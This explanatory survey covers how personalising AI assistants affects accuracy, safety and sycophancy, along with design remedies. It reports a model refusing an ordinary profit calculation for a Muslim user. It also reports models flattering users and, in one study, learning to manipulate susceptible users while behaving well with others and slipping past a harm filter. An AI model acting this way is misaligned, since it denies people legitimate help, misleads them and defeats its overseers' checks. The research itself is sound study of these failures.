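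One model worked through a sum about the profit from renovating and selling a house, but got the wrong answer. When told that the user was Muslim, it refused to answer and called the sale unethical. Such refusals were an extreme form of a common loss of accuracy. GPT-3.5 answered fewer knowledge and mathematics questions correctly with most user identities than with none, though it also declined more unsafe requests. Llama 3.1 and Mixtral lost accuracy too, while Llama 2 mostly became slightly safer.

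Vijjini and colleagues summarise the variation across a set of identities *U* as a personalisation bias score:

$$PB(U) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{u \in U}\big[\,\|f(u) - \mu(U)\|^2\,\big]}$$

Here *f*(*u*) lists the model's utility and safety for identity *u*, and μ is the average over all identities. Suppose the model scores 70 for utility and 90 for safety with one identity, and 66 and 93 with the only other. The averages are 68 and 91.5, and each identity lies 2.5 points from μ, so the bias is 2.5. The three open models in the paper's plot had biases between 1.63 and 4.76.

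The score does not distinguish desirable differences from undesirable ones, so the developer has to look at the individual results. Models generally became more cautious when told that the user was a minor, as a developer would want, but tended to become less safe when told that the user was non-binary, which has no such justification.

The wording of the prompt also affected how often models took the user's identity as their own and began answers with phrases like "As a physically disabled person". This happened in 92 per cent of checks when the system message read "My identity is" followed by the identity, but never with "You are a helpful assistant. I am" followed by the identity, the wording used in the main tests. These models are now old, and newer ones may vary less, but repeating the test on them would take only a list of identities and an ordinary benchmark.

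### Correct answers lost to a preference

A user's preference about style can make a model's answer less accurate. Suppose the nurse asks how fast to run a litre of fluid over eight hours, with a drip set that gives 20 drops per millilitre. The model has to convert eight hours to 480 minutes, multiply 1,000 millilitres by 20 to get 20,000 drops, and divide by 480 to get about 42 drops a minute. Writing out these steps helps it reach the right result, but if his profile asks for very short answers, it may skip them and be more likely to give the wrong rate.

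Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, measured how often personalisation leads to factual errors. Their test, PERG, takes multiple-choice questions from three existing benchmarks and adds a user preference to the prompt. Some preferences are relevant to the question, such as wanting practical examples, and others are irrelevant, such as being vegan. The main measure, the breakage rate, is the share of questions the model got right without a preference but wrong with one.

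Across fourteen models, the breakage rate ranged from 5 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B to 26 per cent for Mistral 7B, with GPT-4o mini at 11.5 per cent. Asking models to reason step by step, showing them examples or having them criticise their own answers gave mixed results. Training on varied preferences did not help by itself. Janus, which started from Mistral 7B and was trained on many different system messages, ignored the stated preference more often than Mistral 7B did.

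The breakage rate sounds like a fall in accuracy, but it counts only losses. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right without a preference. With one, it loses 40 of these and gains 30 that it had got wrong. Its breakage rate is 40/800, or 5 per cent, while its accuracy falls by just one point, from 80 to 79 per cent. Okite and colleagues also report a measure that counts changes in both directions:

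$$\text{variation} = 1 - \frac{|\text{right both times}|}{|\text{right at least once}|}$$

In the example this is 1 − 760/830, or 8.4 per cent. For GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B the real figure was above 8 per cent. With a breakage rate of 5 per cent, these models could exceed 8 per cent only if they also gained some correct answers, so their net loss was probably less than 2 per cent of the questions they had got right.

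Some of the losses weren't factual errors either. The prompt told models to choose a lettered option, but when given a preference they more often answered without a letter, so the scoring software couldn't mark the answer as correct. Those answers didn't follow the instructions, though the nurse might have found them perfectly good.

**The two-stage remedy.** Okite and colleagues' solution, Pref-Aligner, separates the answer from its presentation. One model call answers the question with no information about the user. A second call receives that answer and the preference, and edits the text only where it needs to. These are the breakage rates for Llama 70B:

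| Method | Relevant preference | Relevant and irrelevant | Irrelevant only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences in the prompt | 5.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% |
| Two stages | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

In the first row, irrelevant preferences surprisingly broke nearly as many answers as relevant ones, so following a preference can't be the main cause of the errors. Any extra text in the prompt may be enough to change some answers. The two-stage method avoids the problem whatever the cause, because its first call doesn't include the preference.

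The editing method works best when the preference is about presentation. For example, the editor can cut a long answer about insulin to one sentence for a nurse. If the first answer is short and a student wants the whole mechanism, the editor has to add the receptor and the transporter proteins itself, and can get them wrong. The method also takes two model calls per answer, and Okite and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

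### Personal details where they don't belong

Over-personalisation means using a person's information where it doesn't improve the answer. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides it into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. For example, it is irrelevant for the assistant to mention a drug round when the nurse asks how web encryption works, and repetitive to compare everything to one.

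OP-Bench has 1,700 questions for 20 users. The histories come from long conversations between pairs of speakers, with one of each pair recast as the assistant. The researchers tested six models, each with no memory and with four memory methods. Every memory method made over-personalisation worse, and overall scores fell by between 26 and 61 per cent. These are some of the results for GPT-4o mini, where a higher score is better:

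| Memory | Unrelated questions | Repetition | Resisting false facts | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 71.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 63.3 | 38.6 | 56.0 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 44.4 | 46.3 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 54.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 |
| MemOS | 42.7 | 54.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 |

A model with no memory can hardly fail on unrelated questions, because it has no personal details to bring up. Comparing memory methods with it therefore exaggerates the problem, since they could match its score only by leaving the memory out. The differences between memory methods are more informative. Those that build summaries and profiles did worse than simple retrieval, although one of them, MemOS, was by far the best at recalling facts about the user.

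Hu and colleagues trace the problem to two steps. The memory systems returned entries even when they held nothing related to the question. The models then gave these entries more than twice as much attention per token as the question. A stricter search would solve only part of the problem, because some memories resemble the question but still shouldn't affect the answer.

Filtering or condensing the memories before the model answers helped a little. The methods that improved OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20 per cent, often reduced the system's recall of facts about the user, by up to 8.5 per cent. Methods that did not affect recall improved the scores by at most 6.7 per cent.

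### When agreement is a failure

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating a user where correction or disagreement is called for. Suppose the nurse writes, "I'm exhausted after three night shifts, I'd rather have a fixed rota, and the new pattern is bound to harm patients." An assistant has no reason to dispute that he is tired or that he prefers a fixed rota. But the claim about patients depends on evidence he hasn't given, so agreeing with that claim would be sycophantic, while accepting the other two would not.

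A test therefore has to establish whether agreement is appropriate before counting it as a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, which researchers at Meta published in October 2026, does this with SycoDrift, a dataset of 3,298 messages. Each message is written for one of 953 synthetic users and contains a claim whose validity the researchers labelled in advance. A model judge rates responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and flags any that fail to challenge a claim that needed challenging. The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 92 per cent of 299 responses.

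Across the 14 models tested, placing a one-paragraph profile of the matching user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +6.97 points |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
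| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with a user, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Someone else's profile | Little change |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |

Someone else's profile had little effect, so the cause isn't just extra text or a personal tone. The researchers wrote each message for a particular user, so that user's own profile fits the claim and may make it look better supported than it is. If the assistant's notes say that the nurse works on a ward, his view of the rota carries more weight. Some of that extra trust may be reasonable, but the evidence about patients is still missing.

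Placing a preference nearer the question helps a model to follow it, but on SycoDrift the profile did the most harm when it was nearest the question.

### Why the studies disagree

Real users' data can produce much larger effects. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, asking an average of 90 questions each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a response as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

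| Model | Rate with no context | Unrelated conversations | Student's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 points | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | – | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | – | No significant change | No significant change |

For GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised agreement about as much as the student's own conversations did. The memory profile had a far larger effect, but unlike the conversations, it came with an instruction to personalise the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. Their finding that agreement didn't depend on how well a model understood the student's personality is consistent with this.

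They also studied a less obvious form of sycophancy, in which a model explains a subject from the user's point of view without openly agreeing. Two models explained ten political topics with and without the student's conversations, and the students rated how closely each explanation matched their own views. On average, the conversations made no significant difference, but they improved the match by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale when the model could accurately infer the student's politics. A model evidently needs to know much more about users to mirror their opinions than to agree with their conduct.

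The assistant's role also changes the result. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly generated user descriptions. A judge compared each personalised response with a generic one, so 50 per cent means no difference.

| Situation | More emotional validation | More hedging | More acceptance of the user's position |
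|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 66% | 70% | 27% |
| Judging a conflict | 64% | 68% | 51% |
| Debate | – | – | 70% |

With personalisation, models giving advice were warmer but less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem, while models in a debate became more open to the user's side. Kelley and Riedl suggest that information about a user strengthens the behaviour a model's role already calls for, so an adviser uses it to question the user and a debating partner uses it to get along with them.

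That explanation is plausible, but the advice result isn't clearly positive. The researchers attached random traits to real people's questions. A model told that a user is anxious may blame a problem at work on the anxiety, and a judge would count this as questioning the user's framing whether or not the model was right. The percentages also show how often one response was warmer or more open, but not by how much. A single extra phrase could win most comparisons without changing the model's advice.

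In debates with ten rounds of objections, Qwen3-235B gave up its position more and more often as the rounds went on. Giving it a description of its opponent didn't significantly speed up this shift, but objections that drew on the opponent's supposed personal experience did. The nurse may therefore get the assistant to change its answer more easily with a story about his own ward than with a profile that mentions his job.

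The studies got different results on factual questions, but they also asked different kinds of questions. Kelley and Riedl found that personalisation didn't systematically make models give way on general knowledge, whereas memory roughly halved GPT-4o mini's resistance to false facts on OP-Bench. OP-Bench builds its false statements around each user's interests, so the memory system can retrieve something that seems to support them. Kelley and Riedl used random descriptions of people, which have no such connection to a physics question.

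A developer can't take a single figure for sycophancy from these studies, because each measures something different. The newest models tested did better than many older ones. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change in Jain and colleagues' test, and Claude 4.6 Opus hardly changed on SycoDrift. But these models might behave differently with another memory system or another instruction to personalise.

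### Whether human feedback causes sycophancy

A common explanation for excessive agreement is that people prefer answers that agree with them and RLHF teaches models to supply such answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* checks this against three datasets of human choices: Community Alignment, Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers.

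| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Gap, invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreeable answers only slightly, and often where the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* uses these figures to argue against the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. Chatbot Arena is the exception. Its visitors, who compare answers to their own questions, favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral and personal claims. Annotators in Community Alignment, who had a more formal task, leaned slightly against agreement.

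A slight preference for agreeable answers in the data can still have a large effect on the trained model. Excluding ties, HH-RLHF's annotators chose the more agreeable answer 59 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.35 in the Bradley-Terry model. If a policy starts by giving an agreeable and a less agreeable answer equally often, and the reward model has learned no other difference between them, optimising that reward with β = 0.1 would raise the agreeable answer's share to 97 per cent. With Community Alignment's much smaller gap, the share would still rise to 73 per cent. Real answers differ in many other ways, so these figures are an upper limit on the effect of this simple mechanism.

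The Meta researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on a model judge's scores, not on these human choices, to see whether well-meant instructions to the judge could have the same effect. They had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rule was to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one version of the model to show it and another to show its opposite.

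Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent in the first case and 36.9 per cent in the second, and was higher in the first case for all 20 values. With a neutral judge, it was 37.9 per cent. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to encourage agreement, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that scoring rules can teach sycophancy, but not how often they do in practice.

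In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed poor decisions, and began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It concluded that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. It also reported that memory made the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have stopped the release.

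These accounts are compatible. Paid annotators compare two answers with some care, while a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down is reacting to a single answer, often about their own life. Of the three groups, Chatbot Arena's visitors are the closest to ordinary users, and they also showed the strongest preference for misplaced agreement. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no experiment that separates their effects, so we can't tell from its account how much the ratings contributed.

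### Learning to target susceptible users

Training on users' own reactions becomes more dangerous when the model can tell users apart. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on ratings from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. Some users gave high ratings to harmful answers, such as ones that encouraged a bad habit, and the models reliably learned to give such answers.

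They learned this even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, and they behaved well with the rest. A developer who averaged over all users would find the problem in at most one in 50 conversations and could easily mistake it for noise. This is personalisation, since the model adapts to what each user rewards. A stored profile that describes someone as lonely or easily persuaded could make the adaptation easier.

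Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out harmful conversations. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. The users were simulated and their ratings were the only reward in training, so a commercial system with several rewards might behave better, though the GPT-4o update shows that such a system can still go wrong.

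### What a developer can do

**Withholding the profile.** The simplest remedy is to leave the profile out when a question has a factual answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* recommends this kind of gating, and the first stage of Pref-Aligner is a strict version of it. But some factual answers depend on the user. If the nurse asks whether he can take ibuprofen and his profile records a stomach ulcer, leaving the profile out could harm him. Sorting the notes by kind is safer. The assistant should have the note about his ulcer when it answers a medical question, but it doesn't need his opinion of the rota to judge whether the rota is safe.

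One way to separate content from style is to use one model call to settle the facts and a second to adjust length and tone, though this adds some delay. Training a single model to keep content and style separate is harder. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), who found that training models to sound warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Users may also confuse style with content. Kelley and Riedl point out that people can mistake a sympathetic, hedged answer for agreement, even when a careful reading shows that it isn't.

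**Sharing the safety reward.** A developer can use a separate reward for each user's tastes and one shared reward for safety and accuracy. Adding the two is risky because a high score on the user's reward can make up for a low score on safety. Suppose an unsafe answer scores 3 on the user's reward and −1 on safety, while a safe one scores 1 on both. With equal weights, both answers total 2. If safety has half the weight, the unsafe answer scores higher, at 2.5 to 1.5.

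A minimum standard avoids the problem. The system discards every answer whose safety score *s* falls below a threshold τ, and only then applies the user's reward:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y\,:\,s(x,y)\,\ge\,\tau} r_u(x,y)$$

A threshold of 0 excludes the unsafe answer, however much the user would like it. But this protection is only as good as the shared score. Scoring rules that reward social harmony would let sycophantic answers through for all users, and a policy trained against a fixed filter may learn to produce bad answers that the filter misses, as Williams and colleagues found.

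Whichever remedy a developer chooses, the test has to include true claims as well as false ones. An assistant that disputed everything would get a perfect score on SycoDrift's main measure, because it would never agree inappropriately, but the nurse would find it useless. A fair test uses the same questions with and without his profile, and counts both the false claims the assistant fails to dispute and the true ones it wrongly disputes.

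## Combining the methods in one assistant

A complete assistant needs a user profile, a reward, limits that protect safety and accuracy, and a model that can work with all of them. Methods that work well on their own can interfere with each other when combined. For example, an adapter trained on the nurse's notes can weaken the refusals that the shared model learned, and it stops working when the developer replaces that model. So the developer has to make several decisions together.

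| Decision | Options | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What a request calls for | Writing as the user or answering for the user | Each aim needs its own data and tests |
| What to record | Notes in words, choices between answers, or both | Choices can train a personal reward only if the system stores who made them |
| Where the record acts | Prompt, weights or reward | Anything in the weights needs retraining for each new model |
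| When to personalise | After general training, during it, or only at run time | The shared model may or may not learn to use a profile |
| What users may change | Style alone, or also opinions and some safety settings | Someone has to set the limits, and tests have to cover them |

### Three orders of work

Many personalisation methods start with a finished assistant and then fit an adapter or vector to each user. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized Alignment*, describe the same order, with general training first and personalisation at deployment. They treat the shared preference as the average of everyone's personal preferences:

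$$\pi_{\text{shared}}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\pi_u(y \mid x)\big]$$

Suppose 60 per cent of users are like the nurse, who picks the short answer 71 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent are like the student, who picks it 29 per cent of the time. On average, users pick the short answer 54 per cent of the time. A model that matched this average would leave plenty of room to adapt to either person. But if RLHF starts from a model that gives each answer equally often, and uses β = 0.1, the trained model gives the short answer 84 per cent of the time. Personalisation then has to undo that shift for the student.

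The student also starts further from the average than the nurse does, at 25 points compared with 17. Li and colleagues prove that this holds for any minority whose preference differs from the majority's, and that the minority's distance grows with the size of the majority. If 90 per cent of users were like the nurse, the student would be 38 points from the average and the nurse 4. The people whom the shared model suits least therefore need the most personalisation. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) warns that minorities may also have to do most of the work of supplying feedback.

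A developer can instead include user information during instruction tuning and RLHF. P-RLHF does this with its user vectors. Li and colleagues suggest that the part of each vector common to all users can represent shared preferences, such as those for factual and safe answers. But the training loss doesn't prevent a user's personal offset from changing these shared preferences too.

The remaining option is to leave the shared model unchanged and adapt at run time, by putting a user profile in the prompt or using a reward to choose among several answers. Mistakes are then easy to undo, but the result depends on how well the model already uses a profile.

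| | After general training | During general training | At run time only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | A history or comparisons from each user | Instructions with varied profiles, and comparisons from many users | Notes or a few comparisons |
| Identifiers | An ID that links each user to their weights | A stable ID on every real comparison, but none for synthetic profiles | An account or device that holds the profile |
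| Computing | Training or generating weights for each user | One large run, repeated for each new model | Longer prompts or several candidates per answer |
| Tests | Every user's weights, at least briefly | One model, with many profiles and with none | The same, plus the search and the selection |

For a general assistant, I would be wary of any training order that puts a million people's data into the weights. It is better to train the shared model to use profiles in general, with data from synthetic or consenting users, and to supply each person's own information at run time. The main reasons are cost and how easily the developer can correct mistakes, because the studies of these methods used different models, users and tests, which makes their results hard to compare. Separate weights are still an option for a user with a long history and a repetitive task.

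### Limits as a constrained objective

Guan and colleagues argue that universal values should set the boundaries and that the system should optimise personal preferences inside them. As an objective for each user *u*, this becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[s(x,y)] \ge \tau_s,\;\; \mathbb{E}[a(x,y)] \ge \tau_a$$

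where *s* and *a* are shared scores for safety and accuracy, and each τ is a minimum.

Adding the scores is weaker because a high personal reward can make up for a low safety score, and a fixed weight on safety doesn't prevent this for every user. Suppose a safe answer scores one point higher on safety than an unsafe one, and safety has a weight of 3. The safe answer has the higher total for a user whose personal reward is 2 points higher for the unsafe answer, but the unsafe answer has the higher total if that difference is 5 points.

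A fixed weight can also miss the best acceptable answer. Suppose the nurse asks about giving a drug, and the minimum for safety is 0.5.

| Answer | Nurse's reward | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| The dose alone | 1.0 | 0 |
| The dose and a brief warning | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| A page of precautions | 0 | 1.0 |

The dose with a brief warning is the best answer that meets the minimum. It beats the dose alone only if safety has a weight above 1.09, and it beats the page of precautions only if that weight is below 0.89, so no weight makes it beat both.

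The constrained objective has a loophole of its own, because it sets a minimum only for the average. A policy that gives the dose alone half of the time and the page of precautions the other half has an average safety of exactly 0.5. Its average reward is also 0.5, higher than the 0.4 for the sensible answer. The limit should therefore apply to how often answers fail:

$$\Pr[s(x,y) < \tau_s] \le \delta_s, \qquad \Pr[a(x,y) < \tau_a] \le \delta_a \qquad \text{for every user } u$$

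Training can approximate this with a penalty for each failed answer. The penalty's weight λ rises while failures are too common and falls when they are rare:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(f - \delta)\big)$$

Here *f* is the measured share of failures and η sets the size of each adjustment. At run time, the system also discards candidates that score below the minimum. If none passes, it can try again without the profile or decline to answer.

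Establishing a low failure rate takes many tests. If 3,000 independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Running 3,000 tests on each of a million adapters would require three billion answers. Running 3,000 tests on one shared model with each of 1,000 varied profiles would require three million, which is a strong practical argument for sharing the weights.

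### Who sets the limits

Someone still has to choose the minimums. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose three tiers:

- The company that provides the model must block responses that are very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content.
- That company, or one that builds an application on the model, can add restrictions (things the application must not do) and requirements (things it must do).
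- Users decide the rest.

Nobody can override a higher tier's instructions. For example, if a hospital requires every answer about a drug to state the maximum dose, the assistant still includes it for a nurse who prefers short answers.

The framework assigns responsibility, but Kirk and colleagues leave open which principles should determine what belongs in each tier beyond illegal content. They also acknowledge that anyone with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model without the provider's limits. In a later article, they expect companies to set different limits. One might let users adapt a model to far-left or far-right values, while another might allow only centrist positions.

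That article also lists what is at stake, pairing most benefits with a related risk.

| Level | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Efficiency | Effort of giving feedback |
| Individual | Usefulness | Dependency |
| Individual | Respect for the user's values | Reinforcement of bias |
| Individual | Autonomy | Profiling |
| Individual | Empathy and companionship | Treating the model as human |
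| Individual | – | Loss of privacy |
| Society | Inclusion and accessibility | Unequal access |
| Society | Diversity and representation | Polarisation |
| Society | Participation | Malicious use |
| Society | Labour productivity | Loss of jobs |
| Society | – | Environmental harm |

Kirk and colleagues drew the list from earlier taxonomies of harm, research on technologies such as social media, and studies of language models. They don't rank the risks by likelihood or severity, so a developer can use the list to decide what to test but not to judge how much each risk matters.

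OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how the company's models should behave, gives more specific rules. It has five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set system rules. In ChatGPT, personalisation must not override anything above the guideline level.

Guidelines cover matters such as tone and style, which a model may adjust based on the user's history. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can change these defaults, so that they don't "quietly drift". ChatGPT may therefore shorten its answers because the nurse writes tersely, but his dislike of the new rota shouldn't affect what it tells him about the risk to patients. He can still ask for a letter that argues only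 his side.

A saved instruction such as "always take my side" is harder to classify because it is explicit but also a form of customisation, which OpenAI says should not override objectivity. OpenAI encourages companies that build on its models to follow the same rule, but doesn't require it.

Age also affects what users may change. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 in December 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, so a 17-year-old student would have protections that she couldn't switch off. The summary of the latest update, from August 2026, mentions no change to the levels of authority.

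Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Businesses that build on Claude can change its defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust them within the limits those businesses set. For instance, a user can ask for blunt feedback. Nobody can remove a few absolute prohibitions.

One argument for giving users wide control is that otherwise a small group decides how models behave. Kirk and colleagues point out that training usually relies on feedback from fewer than 100 people, who follow guidelines written by a few developers. Their judgements have no special authority over how someone on another continent discusses religion or politics. Users who can change the defaults may also feel that the technology is theirs. OpenAI adds that if it trained models to obey only instructions it considered good for society, it would be deciding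 what is moral for everybody.

The case for narrow limits is strongest when other people bear the harm. A user can accept the risk of a rude assistant, but the targets of hateful messages haven't consented to the harm. Users may also not have made a real choice themselves. Kirk and colleagues don't claim that users would, on reflection, endorse the preferences inferred from their behaviour. The student can't meaningfully consent to an error in her physiology notes if she doesn't know it is there.

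These arguments support giving users more control over some features than others. Users can safely control length and tone, because they see the result and are the people most affected by a bad choice. The assistant should change the slant of an answer only when a user explicitly asks, and users should not be able to override factual accuracy or the protection of other people. Whether the assistant should adapt to users' political values remains contested, because the effects on society build up over many private conversations, even if no single conversation is harmful.

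### Replacing the model

Providers replace models quickly. OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026 and GPT-5.1 in March, and moved existing GPT-5.1 conversations to newer models. Written notes can still be used after such a change, but a LoRA adapter can't, because its matrices modify one particular set of weights. In a new model, those matrices may have the wrong dimensions, and even if they fit, the model's internal directions will probably have different meanings. Soft prompts and user vectors have the same problem.

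Retraining adapters for a million users would take one graphics processor about 231 days, at the 20 seconds per adapter measured in the Profile-to-PEFT study. Generating them at 0.57 seconds each would take under a week, after the developer had retrained the hypernetwork. Both approaches need the original histories or comparisons, so the developer should keep those as well as the finished vectors.

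Users can also move text between companies' assistants. In March 2026, Google let them import memories from other assistants into Gemini. An imported note may have a different effect, since one model may respond to "short answers" with one sentence and another with three paragraphs. The developer should therefore repeat the tests of fit whenever the model is replaced, even if no profile has changed.

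### Deletion and changing preferences

If the nurse deletes the note that he works on a surgical ward, the system also has to delete copies of that fact in summaries, search indexes and backups. If it trained an adapter on the note, it has to discard the adapter and train a new one without the note.

Shared weights are harder to correct. If a hypernetwork or a set of reward features learned partly from the nurse's data, deleting his note and adapter does not remove what it learned. Kirk and colleagues say it is unclear how people could enforce a legal right to be forgotten against such a model. The dependable method is to retrain without his data. A developer can reduce the retraining needed by training separate components on separate groups of users and combining their outputs. With 20 equal groups, one deletion requires retraining a twentieth of the system, although each component learns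 from less data.

A simpler policy is to keep personal data out of shared training unless the user agrees, and to warn those who agree that their data will influence the model until the next full training run. The developer also needs a record of deletions, or deleted data may return through an old copy of the dataset.

Preferences change too, even if nobody deletes anything. The nurse may move from the ward to a teaching job and start wanting long explanations. An explicit instruction should replace an old one immediately. For comparisons, the system can reduce the weight of each choice with age:

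$$\text{weight} = 2^{-\text{age}/h}$$

With a half-life *h* of six months, a choice from 18 months ago counts for an eighth of a new one. But forgetting limits how much the system can learn. If the nurse makes two comparisons a month, his choices never add up to more than about 18 new ones, however long he uses the assistant. In the earlier formula for mixing rewards, *n*/(*n* + 20), his personal reward would never get quite half the weight. A longer half-life suits stable tastes, such as plain language, better than tastes that depend on a job.

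### Privacy

All personalisation requires data about the user, and the method determines who holds it. The most private arrangement keeps both the profile and a small model on the user's phone. If the small model isn't good enough, the phone can send the question to a larger one, along with only the notes needed to answer it. For the insulin question, the only note needed is "answer in at most two sentences", so the nurse's job and employer can stay on the phone.

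The phone can also choose the final answer. A server writes four answers without access to the profile, and a small reward model on the phone picks one. The server still receives the question, and if the phone reports the nurse's choices, they can reveal his tastes. Writing four answers takes more computing than writing one, and the method works only if the shared model sometimes writes answers that suit him.

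Federated training lets many phones improve a shared model without uploading their users' conversations. Each phone trains on its own data and sends back only the change in the weights, Δᵤ. The server averages the changes, usually giving more weight to users with more examples:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_u \frac{n_u}{n}\, \Delta_u$$

Here *n*ᵤ is the number of examples on one phone and *n* is the total. This method suits weighted shared features particularly well, because phones can jointly train the features while each user's own weights stay on the device.

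Keeping the conversations on the phone doesn't guarantee privacy, because someone who sees a weight change can sometimes reconstruct part of the text behind it. Cryptography can let the server see only the sum of many changes. The developer can also limit the size of each person's change and add random noise, so that the trained model reveals little about whether any one person took part. Because this protection limits how much one person can influence the model, it also makes rare tastes harder to learn, and the shared model already serves people with those tastes worst.

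### One design for the nurse and the student

Suppose a developer wants to serve both users with one assistant. The developer starts with an instruction-tuned model and trains it further on questions paired with many synthetic profiles, including examples where the model should ignore the profile. Preference training then uses comparisons labelled with user IDs, from people who have agreed to this. Every batch also includes questions without a profile, so that the model still works for users it knows nothing about.

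Each user has a written profile that they can read and edit. It separates the user's own instructions from notes the system inferred, and each inferred note has a date and a source. The system doesn't treat text that a user pastes in, such as a patient's message, as a preference.

For each request, the system first decides whether to write as the user or answer them, and asks if it can't tell. It retrieves the nurse's earlier letters when he wants a letter about the rota, but leaves out his opinion when he asks whether the rota will harm patients.

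For the insulin question, the model writes four answers, and shared models score them for accuracy and safety. In this invented example, all four are safe, and an answer must score at least 0.9 for accuracy.

| Candidate | Accuracy | Nurse's reward | Student's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct sentence | 0.97 | 1.90 | 0.85 |
| The correct mechanism in detail | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| One sentence that says insulin destroys glucose | 0.15 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
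| A detailed answer built on the same mistake | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.20 |

With the minimum in place, the nurse gets the correct sentence and the student gets the correct mechanism, whereas both would otherwise get a wrong answer. The system may note that the student has confused destroying glucose with moving it into cells, so that it can explain the difference next time, but it must not treat her mistake as a preference.

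On their first day, neither user has a personal reward, so the system relies on the shared reward and any instructions they have written. It occasionally offers each user two answers to a question they have asked, and gives that user's personal reward more weight as their choices accumulate. It doesn't train an adapter for either of them.

Before release, the developer tests the whole system together, since parts that pass their own tests may still fail in combination. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a suite that could be a starting point for testing the shared rules. It uses a small number of examples to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. A developer could run a similar suite without a user profile and then with many different ones. The thresholds below are examples.

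| Test | Comparison | Result that stops the release |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | The user's own profile against another user's, judged by 200 new users | The user's own profile wins less than 54 per cent of the time |
| Accuracy | The same questions with and without a profile | The system may have lost more than 1 percentage point |
| Safety | Dangerous requests with 1,000 varied profiles | The failure rate may exceed 0.1 per cent for any kind of profile |
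| Agreement | True and false claims, with and without a matching profile | The system accepts more false claims or disputes more true ones |
| Relevance | Questions that have nothing to do with the profile | Personal details appear in the answers |
| Deletion | Questions about a fact before and after the user deletes it | The fact still affects the answers |

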